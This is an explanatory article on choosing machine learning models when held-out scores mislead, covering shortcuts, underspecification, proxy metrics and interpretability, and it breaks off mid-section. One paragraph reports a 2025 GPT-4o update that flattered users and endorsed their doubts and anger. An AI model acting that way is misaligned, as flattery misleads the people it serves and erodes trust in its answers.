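# Using human prior knowledge to choose between models when performance metrics mislead

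## How models are chosen, and where human knowledge can enter

Model selection is the step in machine learning where someone picks one predictive model from several candidates. A model here is a rule, fitted to examples, that turns an input into a prediction. It might label an email as "spam" or "not spam", or estimate the probability of pneumonia from a chest X-ray. The candidates may differ in type (a short decision tree or a neural network with millions of adjustable numbers), settings, or training data. Developers usually test how well each candidate predicts examples it was not trained on, and keep the one with the best score. But the people involved often also have prior knowledge, which is what they know about the subject or the place of use before they see any score. A doctor knows, for instance, that a patient's record number cannot cause a disease. Since the mid-2010s, researchers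 have debated and tested whether people can use such knowledge to choose better than they would by score alone, once they can see what each model's predictions depend on.

### The held-out score

Developers normally divide their data into three parts. They fit each candidate model on the training set, compare the candidates on the validation set, and use the test set at the end to estimate how well the winner will do on new cases. They need separate data because a flexible enough model can fit any training set. The University of Edinburgh course notes *Training, Testing, and Evaluating Different Models* compare a straight-line predictor with one that always gives the same answer. The constant can never beat the line on the training data, even if the data are random noise, because a line with zero slope is a constant. A model overfits when it fits the noise in its training data and then predicts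 new cases of the same kind badly. An extreme example is a spam filter that has memorised its training emails word for word and cannot recognise new spam.

A held-out score is a model's measured performance on data kept out of training. Two common measures are accuracy and AUC. Accuracy is the share of correct predictions, so a spam filter that labels 94 of 100 held-out emails correctly has an accuracy of 94%. This can mislead. If 90 of those 100 emails are legitimate, a filter that lets everything through scores 90% but catches no spam. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, suits models that output a probability, and it does not depend on the cut-off between inbox and spam folder. Google's *Classification*, a unit in a course for developers, defines it as the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen positive example (here, a spam email) above a randomly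 chosen negative one. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1.0. Random guessing has an AUC of 0.5, as does the filter that treats every email alike.

Both numbers measure past performance. Using them as forecasts assumes that future cases will resemble the held-out ones. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) breaks this assumption into three conditions: the held-out data are independent of the models (nobody trained a model on them), the examples are independent draws from one fixed source, and there are enough examples for chance variation to average out. When all three hold, the score is a sound estimate of average performance on further draws from that source. But once the chosen model is deployed, its cases may come from a different source.

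Choosing models by their test scores has worked better than the theory behind it would suggest. Statisticians advise keeping the test set hidden from developers, but machine learning researchers published theirs online and competed on them for years. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, calls benchmarks (public datasets with a fixed test set and a ranking) "the mistake that made machine learning" because they worked anyway. Models that ranked high on ImageNet, the image collection central to the advances of the 2010s, tended to rank high on other datasets too, although their accuracy figures did not carry over. This record is a reason to be cautious about overruling the score.

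### Two different failures

Sometimes a model scores higher on held-out data than it would on fresh examples from the same source. One possible cause is reuse. Google's *Datasets* warns that validation and test sets "wear out", because a team that tries hundreds of variants on the same held-out data and keeps the top scorer is selecting partly for luck. Another is data leakage, in which the training and held-out data contain information the model would not have in real use. This happens, for example, when one scan of a patient is in the training set and a near-identical scan of the same patient is in the test set. Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, found such errors in 17 fields, affecting 329 papers. They also reanalysed research on predicting civil wars, where several papers had reported that complex models beat logistic regression,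 an older and simpler technique. Without the leakage, the complex models did not do substantively better. The leakage had changed which model looked best, which matters more for selection than an overestimate shared equally by all the candidates. Language models raise the problem in a new form, since developers train them on so much of the internet that nobody can be sure which test questions were in a model's training data.

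The other failure is harder to catch because the score is accurate and would hold up on any amount of fresh data from the same source. The model still performs poorly in use because the data came from the wrong source or the metric measured the wrong thing. One cause is distribution shift, a difference between the data used to develop the model and the data it receives in deployment. For example, a shop's recommender trained on last year's catalogue now has to rank products that did not exist then. Another cause is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the collected data but in deployment either doesn't predict it or predicts it for the wrong reason. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an image classifier that identifies cows well on grass but fails when they are elsewhere. A third cause is a proxy metric, a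 quantity that developers measure and optimise in place of their real goal. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) gives the example of a clinical system optimised to control cholesterol without regard for whether patients will keep taking the treatment.

A toy experiment by Geirhos and colleagues shows why more data of the same kind does not stop a model from learning a shortcut. They trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve that task: go by shape, count white pixels (the moons are smaller), or go by position. All three also solve a test set drawn from the same source, so test scores can't distinguish them. The network had learned to go by position,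 and when the researchers moved the shapes around, its performance fell to random guessing. A person would have gone by shape, but that expectation comes from outside the data, which fit all three rules.

Fresh data from the same source does not always expose leakage. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) cites a medical dataset in which the patient's ID number correlated heavily with the diagnosis. A fresh sample from the same files would probably have repeated the high score, which was accurate for those files but worthless as a guide to new patients. A useful test is to ask whether the score would fall on another sample from the same source. If it would, better bookkeeping and fresh data will expose the problem. Otherwise, the correction has to come from different data or from human knowledge.

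On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that flattered users and endorsed their doubts and anger. It began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the automated evaluations had generally looked good and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, but some expert testers had reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI relied on these proxy metrics over the testers' concerns, and later said that was the wrong call. This is a single case, known because it ended badly, and OpenAI doesn't report how often its testers felt uneasy about a model that turned out fine. The testers also judged the model by its conversation, without seeing its internal workings.

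### The 2016 proposal

If a score misleads because of what it leaves out, a person might supply the missing part. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) found a common theme in an otherwise confused literature, which is that people ask to understand a model when its test-set performance doesn't reflect the real-world consequences of using it. Doshi-Velez and Kim explain this need by incompleteness, which they distinguish from uncertainty. Engineers can quantify and reason about the uncertainty in an estimate of a missile's position, for example. A goal is incomplete when nobody has managed to write it down fully, and no amount of measurement will show how far off the written version is.

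Ribeiro and colleagues turned this idea into a procedure for choosing between models. For a handful of predictions from each model, the procedure shows the features (words, symptoms, patches of an image) that counted for and against each prediction. The person choosing then judges whether those features ought to matter, and considers this along with the model's score. In their example, two classifiers sort newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism", and the one with the higher held-out accuracy is "actually much worse". *LIME*, an April 2016 blog post about the method, explains how this can happen. The word "Posting", part of the message header, appears in 21.6% of the training examples, and only two of those are from the Christianity group. The test set has the same pattern. Someone who knows about religion would not expect the word to identify atheists outside this dataset.

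They also consider a case where the quantity of interest is unavailable when the model is chosen. A company choosing a content recommender can compute each candidate's accuracy on held-out data, but often it cannot measure how many users each would keep, which matters more to it. Suppose one candidate scores higher because it puts great weight on features typical of clickbait. A practitioner who knows something about how people react to clickbait in the long run may reasonably choose the less accurate model. The example is hypothetical and includes no retention figures. By inspecting the models, the practitioner might learn the direction of the effect on retention but not its size, so whether better retention is worth giving up two points of accuracy remains a matter of judgement.

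### Two routes to a model's reasons

In this field, an explanation is anything that shows what a model's prediction depends on. There are two ways to get one.

The first is to use an inherently interpretable model, one simple enough for a person to read in full, such as a short decision tree or a sum over a few features. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) makes the best-known case for this. Rudin argues that when the data consist of meaningful features, simple models often predict about as well as complicated ones, and that people who can read a model find and fix mistakes in the data. In Rudin's work on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, while interpreting the results and reprocessing the data led to significant improvements. This is an advocate's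 account of one project, but it describes the kind of benefit at issue here.

The second route keeps the complex model and computes an explanation afterwards. LIME, introduced by Ribeiro and colleagues, explains one prediction at a time. To explain why a model classifies "I hate this movie" as negative, LIME deletes words at random, runs the model on the altered sentences and records how the output changes. It then fits a small linear model to the results, giving more weight to variants closer to the original sentence. The output is a feature attribution, a number for each word that represents its influence on the prediction. Deleting words from the input is one way to check these numbers. In the newsgroup example, the model gave "atheism" a probability of 0.57, and the attributions for "Host" and "NNTP" were 0.14 and 0.12. Deleting both words lowered the probability to about 0.31, which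 matches the result of subtracting their attributions from 0.57.

Rudin objects that an explanation computed afterwards cannot be entirely right, because one that matched the model everywhere would equal the model and make the original unnecessary. An explanation can also match a model's predictions while using different features. Most models that predict reoffending use age and criminal history, both of which correlate with race in the American data. An explanation that used race could reproduce many of the predictions but would mislead a judge about how the model made them. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that an explanation cannot fully agree with a complex model, and they aim for agreement on cases similar to the one being explained.

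The first route is also less safe than its name suggests. Lipton points out that a linear model with thousands of terms is no easier to understand than a compact neural network. Even a readable term can mislead. Vaccination may appear to raise or lower the risk of flu depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. An expert who saw vaccination appear to raise the risk might reject a good model. The two routes overlap in practice. *Methods Overview*, a chapter of an online textbook, notes that even logistic regression needs some computation after training before anyone can interpret its coefficients.

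### Faithful and plausible explanations

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that the faithfulness of an explanation should be judged separately from its plausibility. Faithfulness is the degree to which the explanation matches what the model does, while plausibility is the degree to which it convinces a person or agrees with what that person expects. A program trained on human-written justifications can produce very plausible text with no guaranteed connection to the model's workings. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who reads such a text beside a prediction of reoffending and assumes it is the model's reasoning, and they suggest that this may be the worst case. They also warn that describing a model as "inherently interpretable" is a claim that has to be verified.

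The explanation that helps people choose between models is often faithful but implausible. The model really does use the word "Posting" as evidence of atheism, which is absurd and therefore a warning about the model. An explanation method that shows sensible words whatever the model is doing hides the evidence that a knowledgeable person could have used. An implausible explanation does not prove that the model is bad, however, since the fault may be in the explanation or in the person's beliefs. The cause may also be a simple mistake. *Goals of Interpretability*, from the same textbook, suggests that an effect contrary to domain knowledge may only mean that someone has switched the two classes.

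People cannot judge by looking whether an explanation is faithful to how the model reached its answer, because if they already understood the model they would not need the explanation. An explanation can also help people make better decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and would do better at their task, even though none of the highlights reflected how the model reached its answer. Checking faithfulness requires testing the model itself, for example by deleting the supposedly important words to see whether the prediction changes. Jacovi and Goldberg call a strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn", so the result will be a matter of degree.

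The distinction between faithfulness and plausibility now also applies to language models, which can write fluent explanations of their own answers. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that research on these explanations has overemphasised plausibility. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, still evaluates explanations on both criteria. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), which concerns tools that put a model's internal activity into words, adopts the graded view. It also cites an earlier finding that some explanation methods give the same output after researchers randomise the model's weights, which means that their output does not show what the model learned.

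Inspection improves a choice only if the explanation is faithful enough, the person's knowledge is true of the place where the model will be used, and the person weighs a suspicious feature sensibly against a difference in score. Ribeiro and colleagues tested this by asking paid online workers to choose between two classifiers, the worse of which had the higher score. Such a pair can show whether people reject a misleading score, but not how often they would overrule a sound one, and a developer comparing two new models doesn't know which kind of score they have. The developer therefore needs to know whether, across both kinds of pair, people who inspect the models choose the one that does better in deployment more often than they would by following the score.

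## Why a held-out score can rank models wrongly

A held-out score can rank the wrong model first in four ways, and subject knowledge helps much more with some of them than with others.

### Luck among many candidates

Suppose a team compares 100 models on 1,000 validation cases, and every model has a true accuracy of 80%. Their scores will still differ by chance. The standard error of each score, its typical distance from the true accuracy, is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000), or about 1.26 percentage points. If the models make their errors independently, the highest of the 100 scores will on average be about 2.5 standard errors above the true accuracy, or about 83.2%. *BRIDGE* (2026) explains that a validation score is unbiased for one model fixed in advance, but the winner's score is the highest of many noisy ones. Statisticians call the resulting upward bias the winner's curse.

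The team's choice does no harm here because the models are equally good, but the team overestimates its model's accuracy. Suppose instead that one of the 100 has a true accuracy of 81%. It has roughly one chance in twenty of finishing first, because any of the 99 slightly weaker models can score higher by chance. The team will probably deploy an 80% model while believing it has an 83% one. The ranking is then wrong, but the team loses only one percentage point of accuracy.

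The excess grows slowly with the number of candidates, from 3.2 points with 100 models to about 4.9 with 10,000. For 100 models, a hundred times as many validation cases would cut it to about 0.3 points, but only if the cases are independent. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, point out that 600 segments of brain recordings from 30 people are only 30 independent units if the model is meant for new people. If the team's 1,000 cases came from 50 patients, and a model got each patient's cases either all right or all wrong, the standard error of its score would be 5.7 points.

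Correlated errors reduce the winner's excess. The models are all scored on the same cases, so an unusually hard batch lowers every score without changing the ranking. Only the cases on which the models disagree can produce a lucky winner. If every pair of scores has a correlation of ρ, the excess is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.75 halves it to 1.6 points. Real models are quite similar. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, compared 66 image classifiers and found that, on average, two of them were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, against 62% if their mistakes had been independent. The same proportional reduction in disagreement among the 100 models would lower the winner's excess to about 2 points.

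In *Winning by Peeking*, Zhang and Zhao (2026) measured the effect in their own model-search tool, which had been picking its winner on the test set. A standard approximation for independent errors, the standard error times √(2 ln K) for K candidates, gave an expected inflation of 1.30 points, but they measured only 0.27. Part of the gap arises because they compared the winner with a model chosen on separate validation data rather than with an average candidate. On two thirds of the classification datasets, choosing the winner on the test set made no difference to the score.

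These reassurances are weaker when developers use earlier results to design later models. For k models fixed before anyone looks at the n test cases, the largest error in their scores grows roughly as √(log k / n). Mania and colleagues note that with such reuse, a simple strategy can push the error as high as about √(k / n). *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) adds that hiding the test cases does not remove the problem, because the scores carry information about them.

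A fresh test set corrects the inflated estimate. Once the team has fixed its winner, new cases are no more likely to favour that model than any other, so its expected score goes back to 80%. *When the Winner's Curse Protects* (2026) includes the more general result that averages on an independent test sample stay unbiased after selection. The team can also use fresh cases to compare two or three finalists again. But if it scores all 100 models on them and keeps the best, the winner's score will again be inflated.

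Luck can distort a model's score more when a search keeps adjusting the model to improve it. Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, generated 1,000 artificial datasets of 64 examples each. On each one, they tuned a classifier's settings step by step to reduce its cross-validation error, which is the average error when each part of the data is held back in turn. They could also calculate the true error, because they had written the rule that generated the data. The cross-validation error kept falling, but the true error fell for about 30 to 40 steps and then began to climb as the search fitted accidents of the sample. Stopping the search earlier would have given a better model without requiring any knowledge of the subject.

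### A shortcut in both halves of the data

Suppose two models diagnose a disease from X-rays. Model A uses the appearance of the lungs and is right 85% of the time everywhere. Model B uses a mark in the corner of the image, which matches the diagnosis in 95% of the collected images because staff at the hospital where they were taken tended to mark the films of patients they already knew to be ill. In deployment, nobody has diagnosed the patients yet, so the mark matches the diagnosis only 50% of the time.

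Model B scores 95% on held-out data and model A scores 85%. In deployment, B's score falls to 50% and A's stays at 85%. As with Geirhos and colleagues' stars and moons, more held-out data from the same source will never reveal the problem. With 1,000 cases, B's ten-point lead has a standard error of about 1.3 points if the two models err independently. With 100,000 cases, the standard error falls to about 0.13 points, which makes the team more confident in the wrong model.

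*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka, 2026) formally defines a shortcut by dividing the input into a core part and a spurious part. In the training data, the spurious part carries information about the answer that the core part lacks. In deployment, it adds no information once the core part is known. A model that relies on the spurious part has learned a shortcut. Whether part of the input is spurious therefore depends on both settings, so nobody can establish it by examining the training setting alone.

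They also produced this kind of reversal with real models that predicted which of two optimisation programs would do better on a given problem. An optimisation program searches for the input that gives a function its lowest value. Both of these programs check only whether one value is lower than another, not by how much, so stretching or squeezing the scale of the values doesn't affect the search as long as their order stays the same. A model trained on all the usual descriptions of a problem reached an R² of 0.85 on ordinary test problems (R² is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for always guessing the average). A model restricted to descriptions that stretching doesn't change reached 0.45. When the researchers stretched the test problems, the first model fell to 0.23 and the second stayed at 0.45. A version built on ranks alone scored 0.66 on both sets. Anyone who knew how the programs worked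 could have said beforehand that the scale was irrelevant, though such knowledge is seldom this certain in medicine.

*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) describes why ordinary training readily produces models like B. A model can use the shortcut to fit most examples correctly and confidently. The remaining error on those examples is then too small to move the model much towards the core features, and the model memorises the few exceptions. Methods to prevent this mostly rebalance the data so that the shortcut stops working, but they often require someone to know what the shift will be.

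Model B can still be the right choice. If at least 78% of the images in deployment came from hospitals that mark films in the old way, B would do at least as well as A overall, since 0.78 × 95% + 0.22 × 50% is about 85%. To choose between the models, a radiologist therefore needs to know who marks films, and when, where the model will run, as well as knowing that a mark in the corner has nothing to do with lungs.

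### Equal scores, different behaviour

In the X-ray example, the better model had the lower score. Often, the two models have the same score. Suppose that in a collection of photographs every bird is in woodland and every car is on a street. Model C classifies by the shape of the object, model D by the background, and each is right on 90% of held-out photographs from this collection. In deployment, half the objects appear in the other setting. C is still right 90% of the time. D is right on 90% of the photographs with the usual setting but only 10% of the others, because recognising the background correctly there leads to the wrong label. Its overall accuracy is therefore 50%. If training returns C or D with equal probability, the average deployment accuracy is 70%, although neither model has that accuracy.

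D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this underspecification. A training pipeline, the procedure that turns data into a model, is underspecified when it "can return many predictors with equivalently strong held-out performance". Let F be the class of predictors the pipeline can choose from, and let R(f) be the expected loss (a numerical penalty for wrong predictions) of a predictor f on data from the training source. The pipeline searches for a predictor with low R(f). Let F* be the set of predictors it could return whose R(f) is about equally close to the lowest. The pipeline has no way to choose among the predictors in F*, which is a problem when they behave differently on data from other sources.

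D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a structural conflict, in which the highest-scoring predictor has to use the spurious feature. Model B's mark creates such a conflict because it carries information from the staff's diagnosis that the lungs in the image may not show, so a model that ignores it scores lower on held-out data. Under underspecification, a sensible model can score as well as any other, but the pipeline may not return it. One way to tell the two apart is to train several models in the same way and run stress tests that each check one required behaviour. The models should all show the same defect if the conflict is structural, whereas their results will vary if the task is underspecified, even when the training runs differ only in the random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training.

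Someone who acts on a suspicion about a model gives up ten points of held-out accuracy by choosing A over B, but none by choosing C over D.

A related idea is older. In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman used the name "Rashomon effect", after a film that gives four accounts of the same murder, for the fact that many quite different models often fit the same data about equally well. Later papers by Fisher, Rudin and Dominici and by Semenova and colleagues worked with the corresponding set of models. For a class of models F, a loss L and a small tolerance ε, the Rashomon set contains every model f in F for which

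L(f) ≤ L(best model in F) + ε.

If L is the error rate, the best model has an error of 27% and ε is one percentage point, the set contains every model of that type with an error of 28% or less. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) note in *Predicting is not Understanding* that L may be the loss on the training data or the expected loss on the source of that data. The analyst chooses ε.

Models in the set can depend on very different variables. In *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) fitted several kinds of model to people's credit histories to predict who would default on a loan. A logistic regression was right 73.1% of the time and an additive risk model 73.8%, a difference well within the margin of error. The researchers then scrambled one variable, how much of their revolving credit people were using. The logistic regression's loss rose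 by 23%, while the additive model's loss did not change.

The Rashomon set and underspecification are closely related but distinct. The set is defined on the original data, regardless of how its members would behave elsewhere, and it can include models that no ordinary training run would return. Even a large Rashomon set is harmless if all its members behave alike in deployment, while underspecification can be harmful with only two models if the pipeline might return either and only one works. Rudin and colleagues also explain why standard theory doesn't help choose between models. Statistical learning theory predicts that equally complex models with equal scores will perform equally well on new data, but this assumes that the new data come from the same source and that the data contain no faults that need fixing. Algorithms can now list the models in the Rashomon set for some simple kinds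 of model, so a person can look for a model that makes sense.

### A measure that stands in for the goal

Even a score that is free of chance error and comes from the deployment setting can lead a team to pick the wrong model if it measures the wrong quantity. The team wants the candidate m with the highest U(m), which is how good the model would be in use, but picks the one with the highest M(m), which is what the team can measure. Its loss is the difference in U between the two.

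*DORO* (2021) trained networks to recognise from a photograph whether a person has blond hair, and measured both their average accuracy and their accuracy on the worst of 16 subgroups. Ordinary training gave an average accuracy of 95.0% and a worst-group accuracy of 53.9%. A method that concentrates on the examples with the largest errors gave 82.8% and 66.4%. A team that cared about the worst-served group but selected by average accuracy would choose the first model and lose 12.5 points of worst-group accuracy. The team could select by worst-group accuracy instead if it knew which group each validation photograph belonged to. The study also tried several ways to select a model without those labels and found none of them satisfactory.

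Selecting harder on M can make U worse. Suppose the company choosing a content recommender has candidates that differ only in x, the weight they give to clickbait features. Clicks are M = 4x, and the long-run value to the company is U = 4x − x², because a little sensationalism draws readers in but a lot drives them away. With candidates at x = 0, 1 and 2, the team picks x = 2, where U is 4, its maximum. If the team adds candidates at x = 3, 4 and 5, it picks x = 5, which raises M from 8 to 20 but lowers U from 4 to −5. M and U rose together over the first three candidates, so past experience would have given the team good reason to trust clicks. Goodhart's law, which the book from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems discusses in connection with benchmarks, is a general warning against putting competitive pressure on a statistical measure.

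This reversal does not always happen. If M were U plus independent noise, both normally distributed, picking the candidate with the highest M from a larger pool would still raise U on average, though by less than M. Selection lowers U only if the search can reach candidates for which whatever raises M further also lowers U.

*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) gives an example in which the usual precautions all fail. A straight-line model predicts how well people will respond to different strengths of a treatment. The model is accurate overall, the data come from random assignment, and the analyst keeps separate data for checking. Because the line slopes upwards, the analyst chooses the strongest treatment, where there are few data and the true benefit is zero, though the predicted benefit can be arbitrarily large. Holding out more data of the same kind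 would not help, because the analyst has chosen a treatment far from most of the cases on which the model was accurate.

### What prior knowledge adds

The hospitals that will use the chosen X-ray model may or may not mark their films as the original hospital did. The collected images are the same in either case, so any procedure that uses only those images must make the same choice in both cases and will be wrong in one of them. A radiographer who knows that the new hospitals apply marks at random can tell which case holds, using a fact that the images do not contain.

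Nelson Goodman developed a purer version of this argument in the 1940s and 1950s. He defined an object as "grue" if it is green and observed before a certain future date, or blue and not observed before then. Every green emerald found so far supports "all emeralds are grue" exactly as well as "all emeralds are green". Everyone prefers the second hypothesis, so the reason must come from something other than the observed emeralds. In *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, Scorzato (2025) reviews the puzzle and thinks a definition of simplicity tied to what people can measure directly resolves it, but no solution has won general acceptance.

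Similarly, the review *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021) calls prediction on data from a new source "unsolvable without assumptions on the task at hand". *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) treats model selection as a learning problem at least as hard as fitting the model. Selection also requires assumptions about how the test data relate to the training data, and it is not clear in advance which are correct.

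General rules of thumb are of limited use here because the right feature to rely on depends on the task. Teney and colleagues observe that shape is the right feature for recognising birds, while it may be sensible to put colour first for traffic signs. They define the "underspecification gap" as the difference between the information in a dataset and the information needed to do the task as desired. Someone has to fill that gap with knowledge from outside the dataset, such as a fact about birds, signs or hospitals. When the metric is a proxy, the missing fact is about the goal instead.

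Instead of relying on a person's knowledge, the team could test both models on labelled X-rays from the new hospitals. With just 20 X-rays, model A would be expected to get 17 right and model B 10, and A would score higher about 99 times in 100. Even a sample this small can be better evidence than a long argument about marks. Human judgement matters most when no such sample exists yet, when the true labels take years to arrive, or when the team can't say which of many possible places the model will be used in.

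### When to overrule the score

Suppose the higher-scoring model relies on a feature that someone distrusts. If the feature holds up in deployment, this model is better than its rival by g points. If the feature fails, it is worse by L points. Let p be the probability of failure. Keeping the favoured model then brings an expected advantage of

(1 − p) × g − p × L.

The team should overrule the score when the favoured model's expected advantage over its rival is negative, which happens when p, its chance of failure, is greater than g / (g + L). With g = 2 and L = 10, the threshold is 2/12, or one in six. At a 10% chance of failure, the favoured model is still worth an expected 0.8 points more than its rival, so the team should keep it despite their suspicion. At 30%, it is worth an expected 1.6 points less. Someone can therefore be right to object to the model even if they think it has only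 a one-in-five chance of failing.

For the X-ray models, g is 10 and L is 35, so the threshold is 22%. Models C and D have equal scores, so g is zero, and any real suspicion about one of them settles the choice unless there is also a suspicion about the other.

The team can estimate g from held-out data, but it should allow for the winner's curse. If the leader came first out of 100 candidates and most of its two-point lead is luck, the real g might be half a point, which lowers the threshold to about 5%. Held-out scores don't measure L, so someone has to estimate it by judgment or build a stress test that imitates the failure. With g at two points, halving L to 5 raises the threshold to 29%, and doubling it to 20 lowers it to 9%. Both g and L have to be in units of the outcome the team wants.

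So far we have assumed that p is known. In practice, a judge looks at an explanation and either objects or doesn't, and judges make mistakes. Suppose that the leader's suspect feature will fail in 10% of such choices, with g = 2 and L = 10 as before. The value of an objection then depends on how often the judge objects when the feature will fail and how often when it won't.

| Judge | Objects when the feature will fail | Objects when it will hold | Chance of failure after an objection | Average gain from obeying every objection |
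|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 80% | 20% | 31% | +0.44 points |
| Jumpy | 80% | 50% | 15% | −0.10 points |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% | 10% | −0.40 points |

Bayes' rule gives the chance of failure after an objection. Out of 1,000 choices, the feature fails in 100, and the careful judge objects to 80 of those. The judge also objects to 180 of the 900 leading models that are sound, so 80 of the 260 objections, or 31%, are correct. That is above one in six, so the team should act on them. The jumpy judge catches as many bad models but raises so many false alarms that the team would do better to follow the score.

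An objection justifies an override when the judge's hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate exceeds (g / L) × (1 − q) / q, where q is the share of choices in which the feature fails. The threshold here is 1.8, which the careful judge's ratio of 4 exceeds and the jumpy judge's ratio of 1.6 does not. Two jumpy judges who object independently would together exceed the threshold, with a 22% chance that they are right, but two specialists with the same training may well share the same false alarms. An unfaithful explanation moves the ratio towards 1 because the judge is then reacting to something other than what the model does.

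The result also depends heavily on q, the share of choices in which the leader's feature fails. If it failed in half of them, following even the guessing judge would gain 2 points on average, because overruling the score at random would often be right. An experiment with many pairs in which the feature fails can therefore make poor judgement look valuable. If the feature failed in only 2% of choices, following the careful judge would lose about 0.2 points. That judge breaks even at just under 5%, so following their advice helps only if the top-scoring model is the wrong choice more often than that.

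## How often held-out scores pick the wrong model

Since 2019, researchers have come close to measuring how often the top-scoring model is the wrong choice. They score many models on held-out data, then again on separate data or a separate task. The model with the higher held-out score is nearly always better when the new data closely resemble the old and its lead is clear. When the models are nearly equal and the setting is new, choosing by held-out score can be little better than chance.

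### Rebuilt tests and contests

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. Researchers had competed on both for almost ten years, so they might have tuned their models to the particular test images. The team collected new images from the original sources, followed the original labelling instructions, and tested a decade's worth of models on the resulting 2,000 CIFAR-10 images and 10,000 ImageNet images.

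All the models were less accurate on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but their ranking hardly changed. On ImageNet, the top model fell to third and the fourth-ranked model rose to first, but both scored 72.2% on the new images, so a team that had picked the original leader would have lost almost no accuracy.

The later models lost the least accuracy on the new tests. If tuning to the old test images had caused the drop, these models should have lost the most, because their developers had more earlier results to learn from. Each extra point of accuracy on the old test came with about 1.7 extra points on the new one for CIFAR-10 and 1.1 for ImageNet. The researchers also brought the ImageNet scores almost back to their old level by using only the easiest of the new images they had collected. They concluded that the new tests were slightly harder.

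*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) reached a similar conclusion from more than a hundred contests on Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best predictive model. During a contest, entrants repeatedly check their models against one held-out set, which produces a public ranking. A second set, used only once, decides the winners. The paper compared the two rankings and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

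These results reduce the concern that luck or reused test data leads held-out scores to pick the wrong model. They are weaker evidence about shortcuts, because most shortcuts that work on the old photographs will also work on new ones from the same website.

### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) looked at larger differences between the two sets of data. They trained more than 3,000 models, ranging from logistic regression to large neural networks, and scored them on data from the training source and from another source. In one comparison, they trained models to classify satellite images taken between 2002 and 2013, then tested them on images from 2016 to 2018, counting only the region of the world where each model did worst. In another, the models identified animals photographed by automatic cameras in new locations.

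When the researchers plotted the two accuracies against each other, on a scale that stretches both ends of the range, the models usually fell close to a straight line. Changing a model's settings, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line but seldom off it. R², the share of the variation in new accuracy that the line accounts for, was 0.996 for the rebuilt ImageNet test and 0.984 for the satellite images. For the animal photographs, it was 0.881 among models first trained on ImageNet and only 0.536 among models trained from scratch.

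Even when R² is very high, the line can rank two models with similar scores in the wrong order. The table gives the approximate chance that the model with the higher predicted accuracy will do worse on the new data, assuming that the models' accuracies on that data have a standard deviation of 10 points and are normally distributed around the line.

| Comparison | R² | Predicted lead of 0.5 points | Predicted lead of 2 points | Predicted lead of 5 points |
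|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt ImageNet | 0.996 | 29% | 1% | under 1% |
| Satellite images | 0.984 | 39% | 13% | under 1% |
| Animal photographs, pretrained models | 0.881 | 46% | 34% | 15% |

Some of the scatter is sampling noise in the test scores, so the true rates would be somewhat lower, especially for ImageNet. But the table shows why a high correlation across hundreds of models may not help a team much in choosing between two good ones. Much of that correlation comes from easy comparisons between good models and bad ones.

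Miller and colleagues also found exceptions to the pattern. One was Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue patches from several hospitals that stain and scan their slides differently. Models have to identify which patches contain tumour. Those with 95% accuracy on held-out patches from the training hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95% at a new hospital. The variation remained after averaging each model over ten training runs, so chance in training did not fully explain it. Strong data augmentation, which means training on artificially altered copies of the images, reduced the variation considerably.

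Later work suggests that the strong positive relationship between performance on data from the training source ("in-distribution") and performance on data from elsewhere ("out-of-distribution") is less general than it looked. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) tested a more diverse selection of models and found that the relationship was no longer strongly positive on some real datasets, and in some cases was negative.

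### Models that differ only in their random seed

Held-out scores are least useful for choosing between models that all score the same. To test for underspecification, D'Amour and colleagues created groups of such models by training one model many times, changing only the random seed. They then ran stress tests on each copy.

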